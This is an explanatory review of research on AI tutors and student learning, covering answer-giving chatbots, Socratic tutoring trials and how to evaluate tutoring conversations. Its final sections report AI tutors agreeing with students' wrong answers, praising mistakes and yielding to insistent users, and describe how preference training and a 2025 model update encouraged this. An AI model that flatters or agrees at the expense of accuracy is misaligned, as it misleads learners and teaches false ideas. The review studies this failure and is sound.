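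In the first experiment, with 107 students, those with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions and the others by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the experiments were small. Even in the larger one, only an effect of about 0.4 SD or more would have been significant without adjusting for earlier scores. The results make a large effect on learning unlikely but can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

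The researchers then examined the messages. Overall, 54% asked for solutions and 24% for explanations. By accident, the laboratory's computers had blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment, so students had to retype anything they wanted from ChatGPT. With copying enabled in the second, students sent about three more messages each, nearly all of them requests for solutions. **Of those requests in the second experiment, 42% came before the student had made a single attempt at the exercise.**

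Students who could copy completed 1.7 more exercises in the 45 minutes than students who could not, but they got 1.4 fewer test questions right than those who had completed the same number of exercises without being able to copy. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but understand each one less, while asking for explanations does the opposite.

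This split is weaker evidence than the overall result. The researchers mentioned the extra analyses in their plans but treat them as exploratory, and nobody randomly assigned students to ask for one thing or the other. Comparing students who had completed equal numbers of exercises is also a problem, because an exercise that ChatGPT solved counts as completed. A student who solved 15 herself will know more than one who solved 10 and pasted 5. The comparison shows that pasted exercises teach less than solved ones, but "understanding" may overstate what it measures.

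Students who knew less at the start got no overall benefit from ChatGPT, while those who knew more improved by about two and a half questions. Students with ChatGPT also rated their own learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than students without it who had improved by the same amount.

The paper also includes a field study of 113 students in two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands. The more a student's homework code resembled ChatGPT's output on earlier questions, the lower the student's grades were on later ones. The researchers used ChatGPT outages, which students could not control, to check whether this was only because weaker students relied on ChatGPT more, and the effect persisted. But the later grades were also for homework, which students could do with ChatGPT open, so they are a poor substitute for an unaided test.

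### Why plain ChatGPT sometimes helps

An ordinary chatbot without guardrails can improve learning, which suggests that whether AI harms learning depends on more than whether it gives answers. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates had 35 minutes to read about a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it. AI raised their test scores by 0.28 SD straight afterwards and by 0.21 SD a week later, though the second gain falls just short of statistical significance.

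The most likely explanation is that these students mostly used ChatGPT for something other than answers. A research assistant read the conversations and judged that 61% of the AI users only worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% only had it do the work for them. The rest mostly did both. On the test a week later, the first group was still 0.24 SD ahead of the students without AI, while the second group was slightly behind them. About half of the 211 students had access to AI and some never used it, so the second group was perhaps seven people, too few to support much of a conclusion.

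The tasks also differed. A test on gene editing requires students to know facts, which ChatGPT's explanation contains, while a maths exam requires them to carry out procedures, and reading someone else's working helps less with that.

Contractor and Reyes found six other experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering students away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the two exceptions, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. So changing what students ask for does not guarantee that they learn more.

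### Newer evidence

Later studies differ too much from the Turkish trial to count as replications. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) reports an English experiment on reading, where there is no answer to reveal. On a surprise test three days later, students who had taken notes scored 0.44 SD higher on remembering the text and 0.38 SD higher on understanding it than students who had used a chatbot. Students who had done both scored only about 0.13 SD higher than those who had used the chatbot alone. No group read the passages without notes or a chatbot, so the chatbot may have helped less than notes without doing any harm. The experiment does support having students produce something themselves.

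*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. People did better with AI at first, then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Contractor and Reyes note that participants who asked for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on the unaided problems than those who asked for answers. Participants chose what to ask for, so part of that gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

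The largest estimate comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. It compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change among students who never used it. Six months after starting, students' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The loss was mostly among the roughly 80% of users who finished homework suspiciously fast and scored well on it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

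The pattern fits the idea that copying homework harms learning, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. A 20% fall is 1.4 SD of students' average scores, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. The researchers point out that averaging several subjects makes the SD smaller and that the effect within a single subject is about half as large, but 0.7 SD would still be more than three times the loss in the Turkish trial. Students also chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. If some of them started because they were already struggling, the estimated effect of AI would include a decline that had begun before they used it.

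### Students clicked through hints before chatbots

Tutoring software had this problem long before ChatGPT. The Cognitive Tutor, a maths program from Carnegie Mellon University, offered help in stages. A student stuck on an angle might first see a reminder of what to look for, then the relevant theorem, and finally a hint that practically stated the answer, which researchers call the bottom-out hint. *Limitations of Student Control* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2000) reports from the program's logs that students who asked for help usually went on to the last hint, often too quickly to have read the earlier ones.

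Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, sent observers into classrooms. They called it "gaming the system" when students got answers out of the software without thinking, either by clicking through hints or by trying one answer after another. Students who did this often scored well below students who never did, even when both groups had known the same amount beforehand. Chatting to a neighbour or staring into space had a much weaker link with learning. The researchers then used the observations to train a program that detects gaming from the logs alone, using signs such as very fast responses and repeated errors.

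The link between gaming and low scores may not be entirely causal, because students who game may differ in motivation. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, also argued that some students rush to the last hint because they want a complete solution to study. The logs can help distinguish these students from those who are gaming, since students who are studying the solution pause over it before moving on. The time students spent thinking about the solution predicted how much they learned.

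### When a full solution helps

Those students may have had the right idea. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) gave some students a series of algebra problems to solve and gave others the same series with every other problem already solved. The second group finished the practice faster and then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no such advantage on problems of a different kind.

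The usual explanation is that a beginner has to search for the method, and the search takes up most of her attention. She may stumble on the answer without noticing which steps got her there. With the solution in front of her, she can attend to why each step follows. Once she knows the method, reading it again adds little, and she gains more from using it. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) trained trade apprentices over several sessions and found that the advantage of examples shrank and then reversed. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

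There is some evidence that solutions from a chatbot can work the same way. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment in which 274 people practised maths with or without written help. Those given worked solutions by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those with no help improved by about 2%. People without help had nothing to consult when they were stuck, though, so this is an easier comparison than the textbook in the Turkish trial.

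Research on worked examples suggests that beginners should gain from seeing solutions, yet the least experienced students in Lehmann and colleagues' Python experiment got nothing out of ChatGPT. These findings are compatible because the solutions were used differently. In the algebra experiments, each solved problem was followed by an unsolved one that students had to solve themselves. In the Python experiment, the solution was to the assigned exercise itself, so students could paste it in and move on to the next topic.

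A full solution before any attempt is most likely to help if the student is new to the method, reads the solution, and then solves a similar problem without it. It is most likely to harm if she could have made a reasonable start and has no reason to look at the solution again. A student whose practice counts towards her grade, as it did in the Turkish trial, has a good reason to copy the answer and move on. A tutor can prevent some of this copying by solving a different equation, such as x/4 + x/5 = 9, and leaving her the one from the homework.

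### What to count in a conversation

An obvious way to measure answer-giving is to count how often a tutor reveals a solution. Suppose Priya, who has never solved equations with fractions, asks for help with x/2 + x/3 = 10. The tutor solves it in full, asks her why it multiplied both sides by 6, and sets her x/4 + x/3 = 14. She multiplies only the left side by 12 and gets x = 2. The tutor shows her the missed step and the correct answer, 24, and she then solves x/2 + x/5 = 7 without help. The next evening she pastes in x/3 − x/5 = 4 from her homework, the tutor gives her the answer, x = 30, and she logs off.

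| Revealed answer | Had she tried it? | Her skill at the time | What came next | Probable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 12 | No | New to the method | A similar problem, which she tried | Helpful, as a worked example |
| x = 24 | Yes, with one mistake | Learning | A similar problem, which she solved | Helpful, as a correction |
| x = 30 | No | Had solved one alone the day before | Nothing | Lost practice |

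A flat count records three revealed answers for this tutor and treats them as equally bad. Training the tutor to lower the count would remove the first two along with the third. The count would also be zero for a tutor that never states the final answer but supplies every line before it, one hint at a time. Priya could then write down x = 30 without thinking, just as students did with the Cognitive Tutor.

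Evaluators should therefore record, for each solution, whether the student had already attempted the problem, how skilled she was at that kind of problem, and whether she then tried another one. They should count a solution that the tutor gives piece by piece as a solution. They need to measure skill with a test beforehand, as they would to check whether a tutor teaches at the right level. Their main concern should be the share of solutions given to students who could have started the problem themselves and who didn't try another one afterwards.

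An "attempt" also needs a definition. If a tutor withholds the answer until the student has tried something, some students will type any number to unlock it, much as Cognitive Tutor users guessed their way through problems. One option is to count a response as an attempt only if it contains a relevant step, or a wrong answer that a known mistake would produce. By that rule, Priya's x = 2 counts because it comes from forgetting to multiply the right side, but typing 7 and asking for the solution four seconds later does not.

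## Guiding a student through a mistake

Once a student has made a real attempt and got it wrong, a tutor can work from the mistake. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reproduces a chat that starts at this point. In the problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing, and the student must write an equation linking x and y. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one participant wrote x + 2y = 500.

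The AI tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly wrote 2x + 2y = 500. It then asked how the gate changes the amount of fencing. The participant went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". This showed that the participant mistakenly thought the gate took up the whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate filled the side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant got the equation right.

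Teaching by questions like these is often called Socratic tutoring. It is a form of scaffolding, which means helping by breaking a problem into parts the student can do and leaving the thinking to her. A full round has five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | In the fence problem | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | x + 2y = 500 | The student asks for help before trying, or types a random guess |
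| Diagnosis | The participant thinks the gate replaces a whole side | The tutor assumes a different mistake, such as forgetting that a rectangle has four sides |
| Smaller question | Does the gate fill the side? | The question is as hard as the original, or so easy that it gives the answer away |
| New attempt | 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 | The student follows the hint without understanding it, or gives up |
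| Independent problem | A yard with two gates, with no help | The tutor never sets one, or sets one so similar that she can copy the pattern |

Even this successful chat nearly failed twice. The tutor's first question checked whether the participant knew that a rectangle has four sides, which wasn't the cause of the mistake. Its last question mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening, which nearly gave the answer away. The correct equation therefore shows that the participant could follow the tutor, but only a later problem with a gate could show that they understood gates. The next practice problem was about fences that divide a yard, so their understanding of gates wasn't checked until the final test.

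### Answers, steps and conversation

Researchers built programs that ran parts of this loop long before large language models. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who worked on several of them, sorted tutoring by how much reasoning a student does between one response and the next. An answer-based program checks only the final answer. A step-based program checks each line of working and gives hints on it, as the Cognitive Tutor did. A substep-based program also discusses the reasoning behind a step in typed conversation, and a human tutor can respond to anything. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, gives these averages from a review of earlier experiments (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems):

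| Type of tutoring | Average effect compared with no tutoring | Number of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-based | 0.31 SD | 165 |
| Step-based | 0.76 SD | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 SD | 26 |
| Human | 0.79 SD | 10 |

Many people had believed that human tutors had an effect of about 2 SD, far larger than that of any computer program. In the review, step-based programs were nearly as effective as human tutors. The figure for conversational (substep-based) programs was lower, but this doesn't mean that conversation does harm, because the figures come from different experiments. In 11 direct comparisons, conversational programs beat step-based ones by an average of 0.16 SD, but none of the differences was significant. Human tutors beat step-based programs by an average of 0.21 SD in ten direct comparisons, three of them significant.

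VanLehn argues that step-based help has an advantage because it shortens the search for a mistake. If a program marks only the final answer, x = 25, as wrong, a student has to look for the error through several lines of algebra. If it marks the line 2x/5 = 10, she has one step to rethink, and a hint only has to get her to the next line. Once feedback covers every step, dividing the steps further seems to add little, which VanLehn calls the interaction plateau. In the physics homework example in LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a student who can call a human tutor would learn about as much as one using Andes, a program that checks each step, and both would learn more than a student who gets feedback only on final answers.

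VanLehn's group tested the idea by giving students the same content as either text or dialogue. When a student made a conceptual error, Andes explained the concept in a paragraph. Another version asked questions that led the student to the same points, such as what acceleration measures and what it must be if velocity isn't changing. In the three studies that kept the content equal, students never learned more from the dialogue than from the text. Those studies had only 12 to 26 students each, but a later series of seven experiments also found that human tutors, conversational programs and step-by-step text taught about equally well. All three were more effective than reading a textbook.

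The one exception was that human tutors did better than the text when students who had never taken physics worked with material written for students who had. Conversation may be most useful when an explanation is too hard for the student, because the tutor can find out what she doesn't follow.

Large language models most obviously add fluent conversation, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from that alone. An AI tutor can also at least attempt to respond to a step that nobody anticipated, which may matter more. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, points out that a step-based program can respond only to steps, right or wrong, that experts have worked out in advance. Such a program could help with an essay on why the sky is blue, but with an essay on why the blues are popular it could help only with grammar and spelling.

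Whether a tutor asks for the next step or states it can also affect learning. Cordillera, a physics program that VanLehn describes, could do either. It first chose at random with 64 students, and researchers used the results to train a rule for picking whichever seemed to produce more learning. The 29 students whose tutor followed that rule gained 0.84 SD more than the 64. The groups studied at different times, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but the difference is large for two versions of the same program.

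All these figures also depend on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a 2016 review of 50 evaluations, reports a median effect of 0.66 SD. Results varied greatly between locally written and standardised tests, which suggests that much of a program's measured effect depends on how closely the test matches what the program taught.

### Socratic questions against explanations

Asher and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know whether a modern AI tutor should explain a mistake or help the student fix it. They recruited 400 American adults online, all of whom had failed a screening question about a fence with one side missing. Everyone then did three fence problems, which involved a gate, internal dividers and materials with different prices. A lottery determined which of four kinds of feedback they got after each attempt:

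- the correct equation and nothing else
- the equation with a written explanation and a diagram, the same for everyone
- all of that, plus an AI explanation of the participant's own mistake
- a chat with a Socratic AI tutor, which withheld the answer for up to six replies and then gave and explained it

The tutor stepped in after every mistake without being asked. Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) with its help. A test straight after practice had three harder versions of the practised problems and two questions that went beyond them.

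| Feedback | Score on practised skills | Minutes of practice | Rated helpfulness (1 to 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Same explanation for everyone | 48% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 5.0 |

The Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher on the practised skills than the two explanation groups combined, which is just within the usual .05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = .048). Its six-point lead over the shared explanation alone could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. But the researchers had registered the analysis in advance and predicted that the tutor would bring no benefit, so they are unlikely to have been looking for a positive result.

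The advantage did not carry over to related skills. All four groups did about equally well on the question about a fence with a missing side and on a harder one that combined several features. The experiment had no delayed test, so it can't show whether the gain on practised skills lasted even a day.

Participants thought explanations helped them more than the bare answer did, but neither kind of explanation reliably raised their scores. This was clearest with the personalised explanations, which participants rated well above the bare answer, even though they scored 42% with them and 41% with the bare answer. Language models can easily write a fluent account of a student's error, and a grader who reads it will probably like it as much as the participants did.

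Asher and colleagues think the tutor worked because it turned errors into successes. Within the Socratic group, people scored about 0.41 SD higher on the test for each error they corrected. But someone who grasps the idea quickly will correct more errors in the chat and do better on the test, so this pattern would appear even if correcting errors taught people nothing.

### NUMI and the three-in-a-row rule

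In a classroom, the alternative to an AI tutor is often practice software that already marks answers and shows solutions. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested what a tutor adds to such software. Nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on NUMI, a maths platform made for the experiment. Everyone got videos, exercises and a worked solution after each mistake. Half of the students, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor beside the exercise.

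Before a student attempted a problem, the tutor could offer two possible first steps, one of them a plausible mistake. After a wrong answer, it named the likely error and led the student through the solution with a question at each step. It never gave the final answer. Like the fence tutor, it stepped in without being asked. A chatbot that waits for students to ask questions may get few, as happened in a trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo.

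The researchers also randomly assigned half of the students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They reasoned that students have more reason to listen to a tutor if they can't skip ahead and have to solve the next problem themselves. About a week later, everyone took a short test without the tutor, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that the researchers had randomly assigned to other students.

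The table adds the estimated effects of the tutor and the rule to the averages for students who had neither.

| What students had | Exercise questions completed | Minutes on exercises | Three in a row on first exercise | Right on practised topic a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 8.7 | 13.9 | 30% | 39% |
| AI tutor only | 6.7 | 15.4 | 28% | 37% |
| Mastery rule only | 14.4 | 22.0 | 58% | 37% |
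| Both | 9.7 | 22.7 | 57% | 39% |

The mastery rule alone raised the share of students who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. It led students to do about six more questions and spend eight more minutes on them. A week later, they did no better than students without the rule. The rule also used up class time, and only 56% of students with it reached the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others.

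A short streak is weak evidence of understanding, because a student can get one by answering enough questions. If she has a 50% chance of getting each question right, she has about an even chance of getting three in a row somewhere in ten questions. Students with the rule but no tutor did about ten questions on the first exercise.

The tutor's clearest effect came after mistakes. Among students with the mastery rule, those who also had the tutor got their next attempt right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those without it. They needed 2.2 attempts to get back to a right answer instead of 3.2, but this took them 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3.

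Oreopoulos and colleagues interpret these figures cautiously. The tutor also prevented some mistakes, so the remaining mistakes may have come from different kinds of students in the two groups. Students with the tutor could also ask for its first-step hint on the next question, so some of those attempts were not wholly their own work. The researchers estimate that the hint explains most of the gap between the first question and the second, and that accounting for it would reduce the tutor's advantage after a mistake on the second question from 9.4 points to 5.9.

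The delayed test provides modest evidence that the tutor helped. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of students with both the tutor and the rule answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those with the rule alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .065). The gain looks like learning and not just better test-taking, because the two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised.

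Students with both the tutor and the rule did better than students with the rule alone, who had done slightly worse than students with neither. Across both questions on the practised topic, students with both features scored 39%, the same as students with neither. The tutor may have offset a small harm from the rule, or the differences may be noise, since two questions are a rough measure of learning. A school that already has practice software has little reason, based on these results, to expect that adding both features would raise scores.

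The three-point gain came from the topics the researchers call more difficult, where it was nearly six points; there was no gain on the easier ones. That would fit the exception in VanLehn's physics experiments, where conversation helped when the material was too hard. But the labels are puzzling, because students with the mastery rule but no tutor scored 44% on the "more difficult" topics a week later and only 30% on the "easier" ones.

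### Human tutors who work with AI

Two other trials kept a person in the conversation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools that used Eedi, a maths platform. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a written hint about that mistake and others entered a chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it. All students then tried the same question again.

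| Help after a mistake | Right on the retry | Right on the first question of the next topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 93% | 66% |

LearnLM's lead over the written hint was 28 points on the retry but only 10 on the next topic. Students did well on the retry partly because they had just discussed the same question, so that result greatly overstates what they could carry forward. The next topic is a better test because each unit builds on the one before, but students reached it soon afterwards and the trial did not follow them for long.

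LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic has drawn attention. The estimated lead is 5.5 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial can't show what happens to someone who works with the AI for months, because the same student could have a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next. It also doesn't show how LearnLM would do unsupervised. The tutors found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages and sent 74% of its drafts unchanged, but they edited or rewrote the rest.

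About 44% of those edits concerned the pace of the conversation, mostly to stop LearnLM from frustrating students with more questions. One tutor described LearnLM as digging deeper into an answer when the student had already understood and only wanted to leave. A rubric that rewards every probing question would score LearnLM's original message higher than the tutor's correction.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that advised human tutors and had no contact with students. The trial covered 783 tutors who taught maths by text chat to about 1,000 American students in grades 3 to 6. A random half of the tutors got a button that suggested replies to a student's mistake, and they could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Students whose tutors had the button passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The gain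 was largest for students of the lowest-rated tutors, who passed 65% of the time when their tutors had the button and 56% when they did not.

Wang and colleagues also trained software to classify more than 240,000 of the tutors' messages. Tutors with the AI asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often than tutors without it, who gave about 10% more generic praise. Only these two differences held up in every version of the analysis. The increase in requests for explanation fits the idea that guiding questions help, but it is small. Only about 3% of all messages asked for an explanation, so the increase is roughly three messages per thousand. Some of the gain probably came from better wording or clearer explanations, which a count of strategies would miss.

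The researchers tested the whole tool and did not assign tutors to particular strategies, so the trial can't show which suggestions mattered. They found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores. The trial lasted under two months, and most students switched between tutors with and without the tool, which would have hidden any modest effect.

### Guidance, extra time or having to succeed

When a tutor guides a student through a mistake, the student gets questions aimed at her error, spends longer on the problem, and is expected to get it right before moving on. Any of these could explain why she learns more. A developer needs to know which, because the last two don't require an AI tutor.

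The Socratic group in the fence experiment practised for nearly twice as long as the others, so the extra time, rather than the Socratic tutoring, might explain the result. NUMI shows that extra time isn't enough by itself, because the mastery rule alone increased the time on exercises by more than half but brought no benefit a week later. However, students spent that extra time on more questions and worked solutions, and they might have learned more if they had spent it differently.

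The same result counts against the requirement to succeed, at least in the form of a streak. In the Eedi trial, every student had to retry the question, including those who got a written hint, so the retry can't explain why students with a tutor did better on the next topic. But a chat takes longer than reading a hint, so the extra time might explain the difference.

The best evidence on guidance itself comes from comparing the two NUMI groups that had the mastery rule. Students with the tutor spent almost the same time on the exercises as students without it (22.7 minutes against 22.0) but completed a third fewer questions. They still did at least as well a week later, and perhaps three points better on the first exercise. Guidance seems to have helped about as much as the practice it replaced, and possibly slightly more. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, students whose tutor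 gave hints likewise did no better on the exam than students who used a textbook.

A fairer test of the fence tutor would hold time equal. People who read explanations took about 2.3 minutes per problem, so in the 13.3 minutes that the Socratic group used, they could have done nearly six problems instead of three. An equal-time trial would let them do so, with feedback after each problem, and then give both groups the same test. If the explanation group caught up, the Socratic tutor's advantage came from extra time, and a worksheet with more problems would do as well. If the Socratic group stayed ahead, its questions would have been a better use of those minutes than more practice, and if it fell behind, a worse one.

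Asher and colleagues predict that the tutor would still do better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, who may find explanations too hard to follow. They expect ordinary feedback to be enough for people who could already nearly solve the problems. The trial should therefore record what each student knew beforehand. It would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 SD, and more if equal time reduced the effect, as it probably would.

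A further group could help show the effect of requiring students to succeed. Its members would have to retry each problem until they got it right, told only whether their equation was correct. Comparing them with the Socratic group would show what the tutor's questions add to persistence. Asher and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't show that a language model is necessary. Developers could also write the smaller questions in advance for the most common mistakes, as the makers of step-based programs did. The language model in the experiment cost about 12 cents per participant, which is cheap compared with a human tutor but adds up over millions of students and many sessions.

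Equal time is not always the right comparison. Homework usually has a fixed number of problems, and a student who spends twice as long on them and learns more may find the extra time worthwhile. A lesson has a fixed number of minutes, so spending longer on one problem leaves less time for the others. Researchers should state which setting their trial is meant to inform, and report both the minutes and the number of problems so that readers can judge how the results apply to the other.

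### What to record after a mistake

An evaluator who reads a tutoring conversation can follow each wrong answer through the loop. They should first record what the student wrote before the tutor stepped in, and whether the tutor's questions addressed the actual error. Different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, so evaluators will need test cases in which they know the underlying mistake. For the gate problem, they could script one student who thinks the gate replaces a whole side and another who forgets that a rectangle has four sides. Both students would start with x + 2y = 500, and the evaluator would count how many exchanges the tutor needs before it works on each student's actual mistake.

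It also matters whether the student or the tutor supplies the decisive step. A tutor that asks "What does the gate change?" leaves the reasoning to the student, while one that asks "Should you subtract 10?" has done it for her, even though both messages are questions and neither states the answer. Evaluators can mark where the missing idea first appears in the chat and note who introduced it.

The record should include every mistake, including those the student never corrects. In the NUMI experiment, a quarter of the mistakes by students with the mastery rule were not followed by a correct answer in the same exercise. The figures for attempts and minutes needed to recover leave those cases out, so a tutor that drives its weakest students away would look quick and effective. For each mistake, the evaluator should therefore note whether the student corrected it, the tutor gave the answer or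 the student stopped trying, and how many minutes and messages that took. The record should also include any further questions after the student had shown that she understood, because that is where the Eedi tutors most often had to intervene.

Finally, the evaluator needs the student's result on a new problem of the same kind with the tutor switched off. A tutor trained only to raise the share of corrected errors could do so by giving away more in its hints. In the fence experiment that share was 64%, and a tutor that asked "Should you subtract 10?" every time would probably beat it. Its students might still write x + 2y = 500 when they solved the next gate problem on their own.

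## Accepting a student's mistake

A tutor can guide a student through a mistake only if it treats her answer as wrong. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students react to human and AI tutors, describes a case where an AI tutor failed to do this. A student wrote that a piece of code copies a list and drops everything that isn't text. The code actually drops the text, but the tutor marked the explanation as conceptually correct. The student noticed the error only when the tutor later showed the model answers.

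An AI tutor can accept a wrong idea in three ways:

- It misses the mistake. A student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the tutor marks it right.
- It gives way. The tutor explains that the answer is 5/6, the student replies that her notes say 2/5, and the tutor agrees with her.
- It accepts a right answer that came from wrong reasoning. A student works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the numbers are negative. She gets −3, which is correct, and the tutor confirms it. On (−5) − (−8) her method would also give −3, but the answer there is 3.

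A tutor may miss a student's mistake, give way when the student insists, or overlook faulty reasoning. AI researchers call giving way sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Each failure needs its own test, because a fix for one may not help with the others. A tutor given the correct solution should miss fewer mistakes, but it may still give way to an insistent student, and it won't find faulty reasoning if it checks only the answer.

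### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose a class gives a tutor 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares three invented tutors.

| Tutor | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Share of mistakes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 0 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 95% | 25% |
| Strict | 5 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 95% | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100% |

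The lenient and strict tutors are equally accurate, but the lenient one accepts a quarter of the mistakes. The tutor that accepts everything catches no mistakes and still scores 80%. It would score 95% in a stronger class that got 95 of 100 answers right. Evaluators should therefore report separately the share of wrong answers a tutor accepts and the share of right answers it rejects.

Developers don't always measure accepted mistakes separately. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe the "math error" rate that Khan Academy tracks for Khanmigo. It combines false statements by the tutor, rejections of valid maths and acceptance of invalid maths, so the rate could fall even if the tutor accepted more mistakes. The automated grader that produces the rate also misses 41% of the errors that human experts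 find, though Khan Academy adjusts for this when it compares versions of the tutor.

### Mistakes the tutor misses

The largest test of whether tutors recognise wrong steps comes from logic, where a computer can list every valid step in a proof. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of a university tutoring program. Seven models each played the student and wrote a next step for every proof. Each model then played the tutor and gave feedback on its own steps three times, each time with a different amount of the expert solution in its instructions. This produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

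The models almost always recognised the best next step, but they did much worse on wrong steps and on valid steps that took a longer route than the expert's.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Valid but longer steps rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 26% |
| o3 | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28% | 55% |
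| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 91% |

Llama accepted few wrong steps because it rejected nearly every step that differed from the expert solution. Adding more of the expert solution to the instructions made almost no difference for any model.

Some of the feedback praised the student's mistake. In one proof, the student changed a statement of the form "if not B, then not N" to "if B, then not N", which is like changing "people without tickets stay outside" to "people with tickets stay outside". The tutor congratulated the student on recognising a valid rule. Yasir and colleagues had told the models to acknowledge correct reasoning before addressing errors, but the models often gave the praise without mentioning the error.

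These rates probably overstate how often the same models would miss a real student's mistake. Each model graded steps it had just written as the student, and a model that misapplies a rule in that role is likely to misapply it again as the tutor. The seven models are also old, dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

Newer models do far better in a different subject. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The engineering problems asked for the forces in a truss, a framework of bars. A program wrote student solutions and planted one error in each, such as a reversed sign, and the student asked whether the work was correct. The models found the mistake and named the right step between 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the error.

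Apostolakis and colleagues treat this as an upper limit. The solutions were typed in numbered steps, and the error was nearly always in step 1 or 2. A real student might photograph half a page of crossed-out working with two mistakes in it.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on students' statistics exams and found errors in 7%, even though the model had the instructors' correct answers. That figure includes anything that might confuse a student, such as a bad translation, so the share that would teach a false idea is smaller.

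### Why training can favour agreement

A tutor that recognises a mistake may still accept it, and the way developers train chatbots can encourage this. In a common method, people choose the reply they prefer from each pair, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more replies like those. A student who believes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 will probably like a reply that confirms it. She can't mark the reply down for being wrong unless she already knows the right answer, so her approval is least useful for judging whether a reply is correct when she is mistaken.

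Something similar happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

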